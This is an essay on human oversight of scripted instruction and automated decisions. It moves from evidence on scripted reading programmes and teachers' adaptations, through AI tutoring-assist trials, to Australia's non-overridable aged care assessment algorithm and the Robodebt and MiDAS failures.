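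For every ten extra points on the scripting score, the gain was 1.4 words per minute smaller. An early Kenyan programme used 1,549 words per lesson, and its successor achieved far larger gains with 307. RTI International does not claim the extra scripting caused the weaker results. The newer programmes had shorter guides, but their designers had also learned from the older ones, and the scripting score explained only 12 percent of the variation in results. Observers in four countries judged 59 percent of teachers' changes to be for the worse, so the pattern does not mean that teachers should improvise. The report recommends full scripts for the first lessons and lighter scripts later.

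A newer study from Ghana found the same pattern as Reading First, with clear gains in decoding but not in comprehension. In *How to Build a Reader*, Andersen, Graffy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 low-fee private schools to a programme of partly scripted lessons or to a control group. After nine months, first graders in the programme were half a standard deviation ahead in reading overall and 0.76 standard deviations ahead in matching letters to sounds. Their gains in reading speed and comprehension were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers expect comprehension to catch up in later grades, because a child who cannot decode has little chance to practise it, and they plan to test this on the same pupils.

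### Separating the script from what came with it

All of these programmes included more than a script. Every Follow Through model, for instance, came with meals and with medical and dental care, according to *For Readers Not Familiar with Project Follow Through*. These services affect comparisons with ordinary schools but not comparisons between models.

| Programme | Training and supervision | Materials | Time and other help |
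|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Instruction in Follow Through | The sponsor trained and supervised the teachers | The sponsor's own curriculum | Meals, medical and dental care |
| Success for All | Three days' training, a facilitator in each school, visits from consultants | Prescribed in kindergarten and first grade, then the school's choice | Reading groups across classes, tutors, a family support team |
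| Open Court in Sacramento | Eight days' training over two years, a reading coach | Reading books and sound cards | Two and a half hours a day on reading and language |
| Bridge | Ten days' training, two quick checks on teachers a day | Tablets for teachers, more textbooks for pupils | A longer school day, Saturday classes, smaller classes |
| The Ghana programme | Training, coaching with the help of a phone app | Pupil workbooks | Regular teaching matched to each pupil's level |

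A Kenyan trial came closest to isolating the effect of teachers' guides. *Identifying the essential ingredients to literacy and numeracy improvement* (Piper, Simmons Zuilkowski and colleagues, 2018) compared different combinations of support for teachers. Training, classroom support and pupils' books together had small to medium effects, and adding structured teachers' guides produced medium to large ones. The guides made this the most expensive combination, but the extra learning also made it the most cost-effective. The trial did not test a guide on its own, or whether a heavily scripted guide works better than a lightly scripted one.

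Extra teaching time accounts for some of Bridge's results but probably not all. The gains were largest in the youngest classes, where Bridge lengthened the school day by almost two hours. In the upper primary grades the day was no longer than elsewhere, yet pupils still gained between half a year and a year. Gray-Lobe and colleagues estimate that smaller classes explain less than a fifth of the effect. Skindrud and Gersten cite a Los Angeles study of Open Court, which found that the quality of teaching predicted pupils' scores but the amount of time did not.

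The effect of supervision is harder to separate from that of the scripts. Bridge's school heads looked in on each teacher twice a day and used the guide to know what to look for. Even so, only 52 percent of Bridge teachers in one survey said they always followed the guide, and a third said they followed it "from time to time". The lessons that produced the gains were therefore less closely scripted than the guides prescribed.

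The Ghana researchers also tested additional coaching by training head teachers to support their staff. The extra gains were too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimated benefit of the coaching was 70 percent as large as the main programme's for reading speed and only 10 percent as large for letter sounds. If this difference is real, a script with basic support may be enough to teach letters, while more advanced reading depends more on the teacher.

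### What current reading laws have added

Mississippi, Louisiana, Tennessee and Alabama have recently improved their reading scores, and all four have changed their laws to encourage districts to choose from lists of approved materials. Korbey notes that the most successful states also invested heavily in training teachers to use the materials, so we can't tell from the scores how much the lists contributed.

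Natalie Wexler is less optimistic in *Want Better Teaching?*, an excerpt from her 2025 book published in Education Next. She writes that phonics-focused state policies raise scores in the elementary grades but that the benefits fade later, because older pupils meet texts that assume more knowledge and vocabulary, which phonics lessons do not supply. Most states' laws have concentrated on measures such as phonics training and dyslexia screening.

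The lists are also flawed because several states rely on ratings that do not consider whether pupils learn more. The ratings come from EdReports, an organisation that trains teachers to rate curricula on the quality of the texts, how well they build knowledge and how usable the materials are. Rhode Island lists only curricula with the top rating in every category. Bookworms, which experts told Wexler has the best evidence of raising reading scores, has failed to get top ratings in three rounds of review, and few if any states list it. Wexler sits on the board of an organisation whose campaign promotes knowledge-building curricula, so she is not a neutral judge of which programmes should be listed. But failing to consider whether pupils learn more is a serious fault whichever programmes one prefers.

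An approved list also moves the choice of script further from teachers. Success for All required the support of 80 percent of a school's teachers. Today a district may choose from a state list that depends on an outside organisation's ratings. In New York City, according to several reports Korbey mentions, teachers may not deviate from the mathematics curriculum at all.

### Which judgments could be fixed in advance

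Phonics content and its sequence were the safest things to standardise. The letter m makes the same sound in every classroom, competent teachers agree about it, and nothing a teacher knows about a particular child changes it. Open Court covers its letters and sounds with 43 cards, which first graders finish in half a year. Success for All, Reading First and the Ghana programme all improved decoding, and Direct Instruction did well at other skills with settled answers, such as spelling.

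Scripted lessons have less predictable effects on comprehension. Pupils in Success for All understood passages better, and Bridge pupils did better on questions that required more than memory. Reading First and the larger Open Court trial produced no such gain. A script can include good questions about a text, but a child's understanding of a passage about volcanoes depends partly on what she already knows about volcanoes, and the scriptwriter can't check that.

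On average, the weakest readers gained most both at Bridge and from Open Court in Sacramento, although many critics expect a fixed pace to leave slower pupils behind. However, several of the successful programmes kept checking whether pupils were keeping up. Success for All moved children between groups after regular tests, and teachers in Ghana assessed pupils and matched some lessons to their level. A script can prescribe the check and the response to each result, but its writers cannot know in advance which children will need help.

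Good results elsewhere also did not guarantee that a programme would suit every school. In the larger Open Court trial, girls and first graders would have been better off with their schools' usual lessons. A district that adopts a script because of its average effect still has to check how its own pupils do.

Average scores can also rise while mistakes in the script go uncorrected. RTI International's guides contained 144 lessons on average. If one of those lessons taught a wrong spelling rule, pupils could still finish the year well ahead of a class without a guide, and their scores would not show whether the teacher had corrected the mistake or taught the rule as written. Bridge tests pupils up to seven times a year in each subject and uses the results to revise its guides. Those tests should reveal a lesson that confuses most of the class, but not an error that the tests themselves repeat.

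## Leaving teachers room to adapt a script

When a scripted lesson goes wrong, the teacher is usually the only adult who can see it. Researchers have observed lessons and asked teachers about their decisions to find out whether they notice problems and what they do next. These studies are small, and both sides of the debate over scripts can find some support in them.

### What four new teachers noticed

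*Curriculum Materials for Elementary Reading* (Valencia, Place and colleagues, 2006) followed four American teachers from the end of their training through their first three years of work. The researchers observed each teacher at least 17 times and interviewed each at least 32 times. All four had taken the same training course, and their supervisors thought them all capable.

Stephanie taught second grade in a poor school where 39 percent of pupils read at grade level. The school required a forerunner of Success for All, which followed the same weekly routine of vocabulary, story, questions, writing and a test. The whole class read the same text, which bored the stronger readers and was too hard for many of the others. When the children became restless, Stephanie set time limits, told the class to work at "third-grade speed" and covered fewer vocabulary words, but she kept the same texts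 and methods. She left out phonics lessons that she thought would bore the children, whether or not they needed them. She felt it would be presumptuous to question a proven programme.

Dorothy taught first grade in a rich district and could use whatever materials she liked. She found the first three books in her reading series far too easy, because children could guess the words from the pictures, and the last three much too hard for children who had not yet caught on. Halfway through her first year, she began grouping pupils by reading level. Charles, whose school was almost as poor as Stephanie's, found the standard reader too difficult for his struggling third graders and bought easier books with his first pay cheque. Every Friday he met the other third-grade reading teachers to discuss what their pupils needed.

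The script is only one possible reason Stephanie did less about the problem. Charles and Dorothy knew more about teaching reading and had more books. They had also made their own decisions as student teachers, while Stephanie's supervising teacher had required her to use set materials. Valencia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a required programme from that of scarce resources. Stephanie's school was also partly responsible, since it chose to use the programme with mixed classes of younger children, although the developers had designed it for ability groups in third to sixth grade.

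Hannah, a fourth-grade teacher at a private school, did not use all the freedom she had. Her school let teachers pick lessons from the reader's manual, but she taught every story in order and admitted she did not look at the manual beforehand. In one lesson she spent ten minutes collecting the pupils' ideas about families, which was meant to prepare them for a story about a family. The next day she began the story without mentioning their ideas.

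She did worse without the manual. When she taught novels, the discussion groups wandered off the subject, and more detailed worksheets did not help. By her third year she was choosing more carefully among the manual's lessons and using their structure to plan her Bible lessons, but she still had trouble with the novels. Valencia and colleagues doubt that either Hannah or Stephanie could have built a good reading programme alone in those first years.

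### A rule that nobody had made

Experienced teachers can also stick to a script they think is failing. In *Breaking Away from the Script*, Ciminelli (2013) followed nine teachers at a rural American school in 2009–10, when most of them had just started using Fundations, a phonics programme with a daily 30-minute lesson. The teachers had 3 to 42 years' experience. Ciminelli observed and interviewed each of them four times, and also interviewed the principal.

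In December Ciminelli watched a kindergarten teacher lead a lesson on writing the letter t with the manual in her hand. The teacher told the children to put their markers on the "sky line", the programme's name for the top writing line. A child asked, "Sky line?" and the teacher carried on without answering. In March the same teacher taught the letter m without the manual. She chatted with the children about their drawings and, when they had written two m's, told them they had spelled her favourite sweets. Ciminelli thinks the second lesson did more for the children's understanding, but she did not test whether they learned the letter any better.

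All nine teachers had complained about the script in the autumn, but most had followed it anyway. Some wanted to learn the programme before changing it. They had also heard that pupils would succeed if teachers used it as designed, and most believed that the principal expected them to read the script word for word. The reading specialist, who had taught for 42 years, at first thought she was the only one having trouble keeping to it.

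The principal had told Ciminelli in September that he hoped teachers would depart from the script once they knew it. One first-grade teacher was too angry to speak to him that month. When she told him after Christmas what she had changed, he had no objection and asked why the others were not doing the same. He learned at a meeting in late January that they thought they were not allowed to. Teachers then began to end lessons after 30 minutes instead of 45 and to skip exercises their pupils had already mastered. A special education teacher slowed the programme down and added daily practice with common words.

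The principal said he had never reprimanded anyone for leaving the script, but the teachers still spent about half the school year following a rule he had not meant to make. A caseworker told that an AI recommendation is "only advice" may be just as unsure whether her manager means it.

### How enforcement hides what teachers change

Stephanie's school checked on pace. She had to keep up with the other second-grade teachers and give the same test every Friday. After three years, she named pacing as what had really improved, but she was also beginning to wonder whether she was teaching reading well. A pacing check shows a manager which page a class has reached, but not whether the pupils understood the earlier pages.

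Visits to check that teachers are following the guide have a similar weakness. At Bridge, many teachers departed from it even with twice-daily checks. A short visit can reveal that a teacher is on the wrong page, but the observer may not learn why.

Managers also cannot tell which teachers are changing a script by asking which ones dislike it. For *Teachers' Responses to Success for All*, Datnow and Castellano (2000) interviewed and observed teachers in two schools and sorted them into four groups, from strong supporters to resisters. Almost all of them adapted the programme, although its developers insisted that they follow it closely. A teacher's support for the programme did not necessarily predict how closely she followed it. Many teachers felt that it limited their autonomy and creativity but wanted to keep it because they thought it helped their pupils.

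If nearly all teachers adapt a script and few say so, the district that bought it cannot tell how well the script itself works. *Creativity Took Over* quotes a warning that evaluators cannot credit a curriculum with a result unless they are reasonably sure that teachers used it as intended. A district with good scores may be crediting the script for fixes its teachers made. Bad changes also go unnoticed when teachers don't report them, and there may be many, since RTI International's observers judged most of the changes they saw to be for the worse. In the Fundations school, one teacher told Ciminelli that nobody came in to see what she was doing. Another said the district did not care what teachers used as long as scores kept rising. These teachers had plenty of freedom, but the district had no way to learn which of their changes worked.

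Stephanie's district paid her to write adaptations that all its second-grade teachers could use with low-achieving pupils. But it did not reconsider the programme itself, and her school bought another packaged programme to prepare first graders for it.

### The case for the script

Amanda Rigell taught English for 13 years without a script and considered scripted curricula an insult to teachers. She had co-written a critical analysis of one, *Wit and Wisdom*, before she interviewed teachers in a small district that had been using it for four years. Rigell (2022) reports in *I Can't Say That I Hate It* that they mostly liked it. Some said it had raised their expectations of pupils. Teachers also valued the support it gave new colleagues and the consistency it offered children who moved between the district's schools.

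Rigell's findings are more convincing because they went against her opinion. But the teachers overwhelmingly said they accepted the curriculum because they trusted the district's administrators and were free to modify it. They had to make some changes, since the district expected them to teach 90-minute lessons in 70-minute classes. Many missed creating their own lessons, and none could describe how the district had chosen the curriculum. Teachers in a stricter district might have given her very different answers.

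The teachers in Ciminelli's study also became less critical of scripted teaching once they had more room to adapt it. The kindergarten teacher, who had taught for 20 years, was less negative about Fundations by her third interview and thought it fine as a small part of her teaching.

Complete freedom also has drawbacks. Rigell remembers years when planning everything herself left her "feeling adrift". *Learning from Curriculum Materials* (2008), which followed new English teachers over time, reports that they spent an enormous amount of time looking for materials and that what they found strongly shaped their ideas about teaching. A new teacher without a script may depend on whatever she happens to find.

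These studies can explain how a teacher comes to persist with a failing lesson, but they are too small to show how often it happens. The researchers did not assign teachers to scripts at random, so the teachers may have differed from the start. They also did not put a known mistake in a script and count how many teachers caught it, which would be the most direct test of front-line oversight.

### Whether support should loosen with experience

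One compromise is to give new teachers a full script and loosen it as they gain experience, which is close to what RTI International recommends. The nine teachers in Ciminelli's study roughly followed this path within a year, and Hannah became more selective as she got to know her manual.

Years of service are a poor guide to when to loosen a script. After three years, Stephanie was little better prepared to plan her own lessons, because she had spent that time keeping pace with a programme that left her few decisions. Charles and Dorothy made good choices from their first year. Valencia and colleagues found that all four teachers mostly kept to the approach they had started with. Teachers' experience also made no detectable difference to Bridge's results, so an experienced teacher may still benefit from a detailed guide.

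It would make more sense to loosen a script when a teacher has shown that she can make a particular decision well. She can only show this if she is allowed to make some decisions early. From the first week, a new teacher could choose which exercises to repeat, and she could take over the pace of the lessons once her pupils' work showed that she was choosing well.

### Guides that explain their steps

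Teachers can adapt a lesson more sensibly if they know what each step is for. The education researchers Deborah Ball and David Cohen argued in 1996 that curriculum materials could help teachers learn, but that teachers' guides often failed to explain their suggestions. Elizabeth Davis and Joseph Krajcik developed the idea in 2005, arguing that a teacher who understands the reason for a recommendation can apply it in other lessons.

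Explanations in the script might have helped both teachers who struggled in the study by Valencia and colleagues. An explanation of why the programme grouped children by ability could have warned Stephanie's school against teaching the whole class together. A note beside Hannah's exercise on families could have reminded her to return to the pupils' ideas when they read the story. But Hannah did not read her manual before lessons, so a long explanation at the front would not have helped her. RTI International's best results came from its leaner guides, which is another reason to keep explanations to a sentence or two beside the relevant step.

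Another approach is to tell teachers which parts of a lesson they may change. The Shanker Institute's *Beyond Scripts* calls this structured adaptation and describes how it works in World of Words, a vocabulary programme developed by Susan Neuman. Teachers must introduce the target words and connect them to big ideas, but they can adjust the script to draw children into conversation or make a question easier. *Studying Implementation Within a Continuous-Improvement Process* quotes a similar distinction from Paul LeMahieu of the Carnegie Foundation. He defines fidelity as doing exactly what the developers say, and integrity as doing what matters most while allowing for local needs.

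Structured adaptation removes teachers' reason to hide changes to the parts of a lesson they are free to alter. It also requires developers to know which parts matter. The evaluations of scripted programmes mostly tested whole packages, so the developers' choice of which parts to keep fixed may be a best guess.

### Tutor CoPilot

AI can offer a teacher suggestions during the lesson and leave her to choose among them. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of such a system in live tutoring. The researchers worked with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors taught mathematics by text chat, and a school district in the southern United States. The trial included 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in third to sixth grade who had fallen behind.

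A tutor who wanted help, for example after a pupil's mistake, could press a button. The software sent the topic and up to ten recent messages, with names removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4, which drafted three possible replies. Each used a different strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The researchers based the model's instructions on experienced teachers' spoken accounts of how they respond to mistakes. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for another, choose from seven more strategies or ignore the suggestions.

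Pupils had to pass a short test to move on to the next topic. They passed in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool and 62 percent when the tutor did not. Lower-rated tutors gained most, and their pupils' pass rate rose from 56 to 65 percent. For pupils of the least experienced tutors, it rose from 61 to 68 percent. The gains shrank as tutors' ratings or experience increased. These results support giving more help to people with less skill, and they are better evidence for it than the classroom studies offer. Wang and colleagues put the cost at about $20 per tutor per year.

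Tutors left the tool alone in most sessions. If having the button made no difference when nobody pressed it, the whole gain came from the sessions in which someone did. The researchers estimate the gain in those sessions at 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used the tool in about

4 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.29

of their sessions, or roughly three in ten.

Tutors with access were about 10 percent more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and about 10 percent less likely to offer generic praise. These changes are small in absolute terms. A tutor sent about 58 messages per session, and about 3 percent of all messages asked for an explanation, so the increase is roughly one extra request every six sessions.

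Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by pupils' end-of-year mathematics scores. Those scores did not improve significantly, but the trial lasted only seven weeks and pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. A pupil who passes more of the short tests has probably learned something, though this is weaker evidence than a better score months later. One of the two lead authors had worked part-time for the tutoring company to build the tool into its platform.

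The design relies on the tutor to realise when she needs help, press the button and judge the reply. Some tutors found the suggestions "too smart" for the pupils' grade and simplified them. The trial did not measure how often tutors passed on bad suggestions, and the researchers left to future work how well tutors retain what they learn from the tool. Studies of deskilling in medicine and programming give some reason to check this.

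### Trials since Tutor CoPilot

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a later British trial in which the AI had a larger role, drafting every message to the pupil. An expert tutor revised each draft until she would have been happy to send it herself. The trial included 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Pupils who received the supervised AI messages solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils who chatted with human tutors alone. Several tutors said they had learned new teaching methods from the drafts.

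Those tutors were experts who knew their job was to check each message. A less skilled tutor might miss more, and an expert might check less carefully after a year of good drafts. Google and Eedi also had a commercial interest in the result, since the trial tested Google's model on Eedi's platform.

*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) studied the effect of adding human tutors for pupils who already used AI mathematics software. After the tutors arrived, pupils spent 31 percent more time on task and became proficient in 42 percent more skills. The researchers compared the same pupils before and after, so something else that changed during the year could account for part of the gain.

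Evidence on AI tools for teachers is growing slowly. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence on AI in schools. They concluded that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors, as it was in the Tutor CoPilot trial. By November, the same Stanford group's update of the review (SCALE Initiative, 2026) had 52 studies, but research on tools for pupils had grown faster than research on tools for teachers. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* concludes that current research supports using AI to strengthen human tutors rather than replace them. Susanna Loeb, who co-authored both reviews, also worked on the Tutor CoPilot trial.

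### One lesson with two guides

Suppose a class of seven-year-olds is learning that an e at the end of a word usually makes the vowel before it long, so that "hop" becomes "hope". The practice list is "made", "hope", "cube" and, by mistake, "have", which does not follow the rule.

In the scripted version, the teacher states the rule and the class reads the list aloud together. If a child misreads a word, the teacher says it correctly and the child repeats it. The explanatory guide has the same list but adds three sentences: "This exercise teaches children to check the end of a word before choosing the vowel sound. Every word should follow the rule. If a child may know the words by heart, try an invented word such as 'vope'."

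| What happens | A teacher following the script | A teacher using the explanatory guide |
|---|---|---|
| A child reads "have" to rhyme with "cave" | Corrects the child, who applied the rule properly | Can see that the word is the problem and remove it |
| A child reads every word correctly from memory | Moves on | Tries "vope" and finds that the child does not know the rule |
| The whole class has already learned the rule | Finishes the list | Can stop early, because she knows what the list is for |
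| A child mouths the words while the others read | Probably does not notice | Probably does not notice either, since the guide does not mention it |

A teacher who knows a lot about spelling would notice that "have" doesn't belong on the list with either guide. The explanation helps most when the teacher is new or teaching outside her subject, as many teachers with scripts are. But removing the word helps only her own class, and other classes will keep practising it until someone tells the publisher. A teacher who thinks she is not allowed to change the list is unlikely to tell the publisher that she did.

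## Deciding who has the final say

Australian aged care assessors lack the freedom a teacher has to leave a wrong word out of her own class's practice list. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor who sees someone about ongoing help at home has had to accept the funding level that an algorithm produces, even if she is sure it is wrong.

The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, the questionnaire and software that Australia uses to assess older people for subsidised care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning that it applies the same fixed rules to everyone and does not learn from new cases. The dispute is therefore mostly about who may overrule the algorithm, and much less about how advanced it is.

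### From the interview to the funding level

An assessment begins with an interview, which can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. The assessor asks what the person can do and, if the answers call for it, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests for things such as memory and mobility. Officials told a Senate hearing that assessors did about 24 percent of assessments by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

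She enters most of the answers as fixed responses. The algorithm then works in three stages, which officials describe in papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first stage uses the person's functional abilities, and the second accounts for how far existing help meets the person's needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of another person with similar abilities and help. The publicly available Aged Care Rules set out the first two stages but omit the third stage's regression equations, which give each factor a statistical weight.

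The result is a funding level in the Support at Home program, a place in a separate home support program, or a finding that the person does not qualify for ongoing help. A second algorithm sets the person's priority.

The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but neither the classification nor the priority depends on them. Suppose she writes that a man's daughter, who helps him wash, is moving abroad next month. If no fixed question covers this, he gets the same funding as if his daughter were staying. The notes do help the assessor write his support plan, which sets out how he might use the money. Assessors in the trials told the department they valued the notes.

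Finally, a delegate, the person with legal authority to make the decision, approves the result but is not allowed to change the classification. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, an official in charge of home support operations, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment". According to Atkinson, a human still makes a decision, which is to run the algorithm and confirm that the entries accurately describe the person being assessed.

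That is a real check, but it covers only the entries. A delegate who finds a mistake in them can request a correction within 42 days. She has no remedy when every entry is right and the result still makes no sense, although this is when an experienced clinician has most to add. She has the knowledge and skill that oversight requires and lacks only the power to act on them.

The binding result also does little to reduce the assessor's workload, because she still has to hold the interview, do the tests and write the plan. The audit office reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. Letting the assessor change a classification at the end would add minutes to a visit that may already have taken three hours.

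### Why the government wanted one answer

The government's case is that the old system treated people unequally. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that people with similar clinical needs received vastly different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20 to 25 percent of the old Home Care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 percent.

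At least some of the gap probably came from assessors applying different standards, because it is too large to be easily explained by differences in residents' age or health. Someone in a stricter region could not have known this, because no single assessment would reveal it.

Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion that recipients of the old packages had not spent, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, went further and described A$4 billion as incorrectly allocated. The total alone doesn't establish that, because it doesn't distinguish people who didn't need the money from those who were saving it for a crisis or had no local provider with staff to send.

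In the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the government designed the tool to make assessments consistent, but thinks that many features of the program operate as ways of rationing care and limiting spending. The two aims are compatible, but consistency requires assessors to apply the same standard whether an override raises or lowers funding, while someone worried about spending will mainly fear overrides that raise it.

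### How the override disappeared

Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson told the hearing that assessors could override the result during that trial. A live trial in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments over three months. Officials told the hearing that, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override.

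The department had meanwhile hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data from the live trial. The reviewers examined whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. They stated in their report that their scope did not include whether the system performed well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also advised running such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They understood that the department would first test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how much final responsibility a person would keep.

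The reviewers found gaps in the data too. Assessors used the scales for incontinence and for depression with fewer than 3 percent of people, probably because few met the criteria for them. During the first half of the trial, they hardly used the memory tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded them. Two years later, officials prepared to tell anyone who asked that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

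Assessment organisations learned of the new limits on 31 October 2025, the day before they took effect. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not override it to move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. Officials drafted a reply in case someone asked how the department would know that the result was right once assessors could not use their judgment. Staff were to say that the department had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments and would monitor it.

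This reply relies on the trial for something it was not designed to test. The department tried out the questions on thousands of people and used their answers to develop the classification, but it did not show that the finished version, with no override, gave people the right level of care. Critics have overstated the point in the other direction. The Aged Care Guide, an industry site, reports evidence at a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before its rollout.

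The legal basis was also hard to follow. The department told assessors that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribed the criteria for each level and left no room for a different level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section did not mention overrides and that the ban on them appeared in a user guide. Scarr, who sits on the committee that examined the Rules, said nobody had suggested to the committee that such guidelines would follow.

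The software still has an override button for the permitted cases, and assessors who use it must give a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. An assessor who disagrees with a classification can therefore record her disagreement only by overriding it against the instructions of the department, which is her employer's main customer.

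### What the review figures can show

An older person who disagrees with the classification has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to review it. Two sets of figures on these reviews give very different impressions.

At the Senate hearing, Pugh said the department had registered around 800 requests since 1 November. According to Healthed, that total was as of late March 2026. The department had finalised 181 requests and changed the decision in 24 of those, or about 13 percent. His figures covered decisions by assessment organisations under the new Act, which can include refusals of access as well as funding levels.

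The Aged Care Guide gave a later tally while senators were considering a bill to restore the override. Reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. If one counts only the reviews that reached a decision on the merits, the share changed is

132 ÷ (92 + 132) ≈ 0.59.

About 24 percent of all 541 requests led to a changed decision. Pugh's 13 percent may count withdrawn requests as finalised, and if so, 24 percent is the fairer comparison. A minister and an opponent could both cite the results truthfully, because most requests changed nothing but reviewers changed most of the decisions they examined.

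Neither figure is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and many people with a bad result never ask. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, 800 requests in five months would have come from about 1 percent of the people assessed. The other 99 percent may have been satisfied, or may have been too ill or confused to object. The Inspector-General argues that complaints are not a sufficient safeguard because they put the burden on people who may lack the confidence, support or capacity to use a formal process.

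A reviewer also has to apply the criteria in the Rules, so reviews presumably often succeed because someone has corrected the facts, as in the Arkansas appeals.

### The Ombudsman and the Senate

In September 2025, weeks before the override disappeared, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) explained why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential.

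The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the findings that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to the result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

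The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". In an October 2025 email that the department later released, an official had written that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because an expert could understand the equations if she had them, but the department had not published them. It released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outsiders could reproduce a person's result.

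The investigation's findings are about law, explanation and administration. It did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, so it does not show that assessors would have done better.

Other evidence on accuracy is thin. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it knows of more than 150 cases of incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, and examples collected by an interested party cannot show how common errors are. A critique in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them, but that depends on how it combines them. Independent errors partly cancel when scores are added, but a single error can do more damage if it puts a person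 on the wrong side of a threshold. The critique also says, more convincingly, that no studies have examined how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need.

On 2 July 2026, before the Ombudsman reported, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the party sponsored the bill with the opposition Coalition and Senator Pocock. It would let assessors overturn a result if they believed it understated the person's needs or priority. HelloCare (2026), another industry site, reports that notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and that people assessed since November 2025 could seek a new assessment. The governing Labor party opposed the bill, which had not become law when the Ombudsman reported.

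The bill would let assessors raise a classification but not lower one. This would protect people from the more dangerous error, since too little care can put someone in hospital. But it would leave excessive awards uncorrected, and these were half of the government's complaint about the old system. Differences between regions could also return if some assessors overrode classifications often and others rarely did.

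*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that, on the day of the vote, the minister promised the government would create its own form of human oversight for contested results. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. The Ombudsman had recommended a broader law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

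### Robodebt, MiDAS and a law the software ignored

Peter Willcocks, one of the government's own advisers on aged care, likens the assessment tool to Robodebt, according to the Aged Care Guide. Both weakened the human check on automated results, but the comparison is unfair in one respect. Robodebt's averaging created debts that people did not owe, and the scheme was unlawful. Nobody has shown a comparable fault in the aged care algorithm, and the Ombudsman agreed with the department that the law requires assessors to accept its results.

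Robodebt removed Centrelink workers' checks on each mismatch, and Colleen Taylor was not the only person to object. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, began ruling that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal against his rulings would have led to a public decision, but the government did not appeal and continued averaging. Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges the finding that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

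Michigan made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared what claimants declared with what employers reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and when the software spread them evenly over the weeks, someone who had worked one month and claimed benefits the next could appear to have been paid while unemployed. The agency sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case, and the penalty was four times the disputed benefits.

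Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem, partly through a federal lawsuit in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then reviewed its past decisions and found that 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of the roughly 23,000 in which an employee had played some part.

The second figure shows that adding a person does not by itself solve the problem, since the agency still wrongly accused thousands of people when employees were involved. An employee who starts from the software's version of someone's earnings, and has little time to question it, will reproduce many of its errors. The employees may have handled different kinds of case, so comparing the two rates is not a clean test of what a human check achieves.

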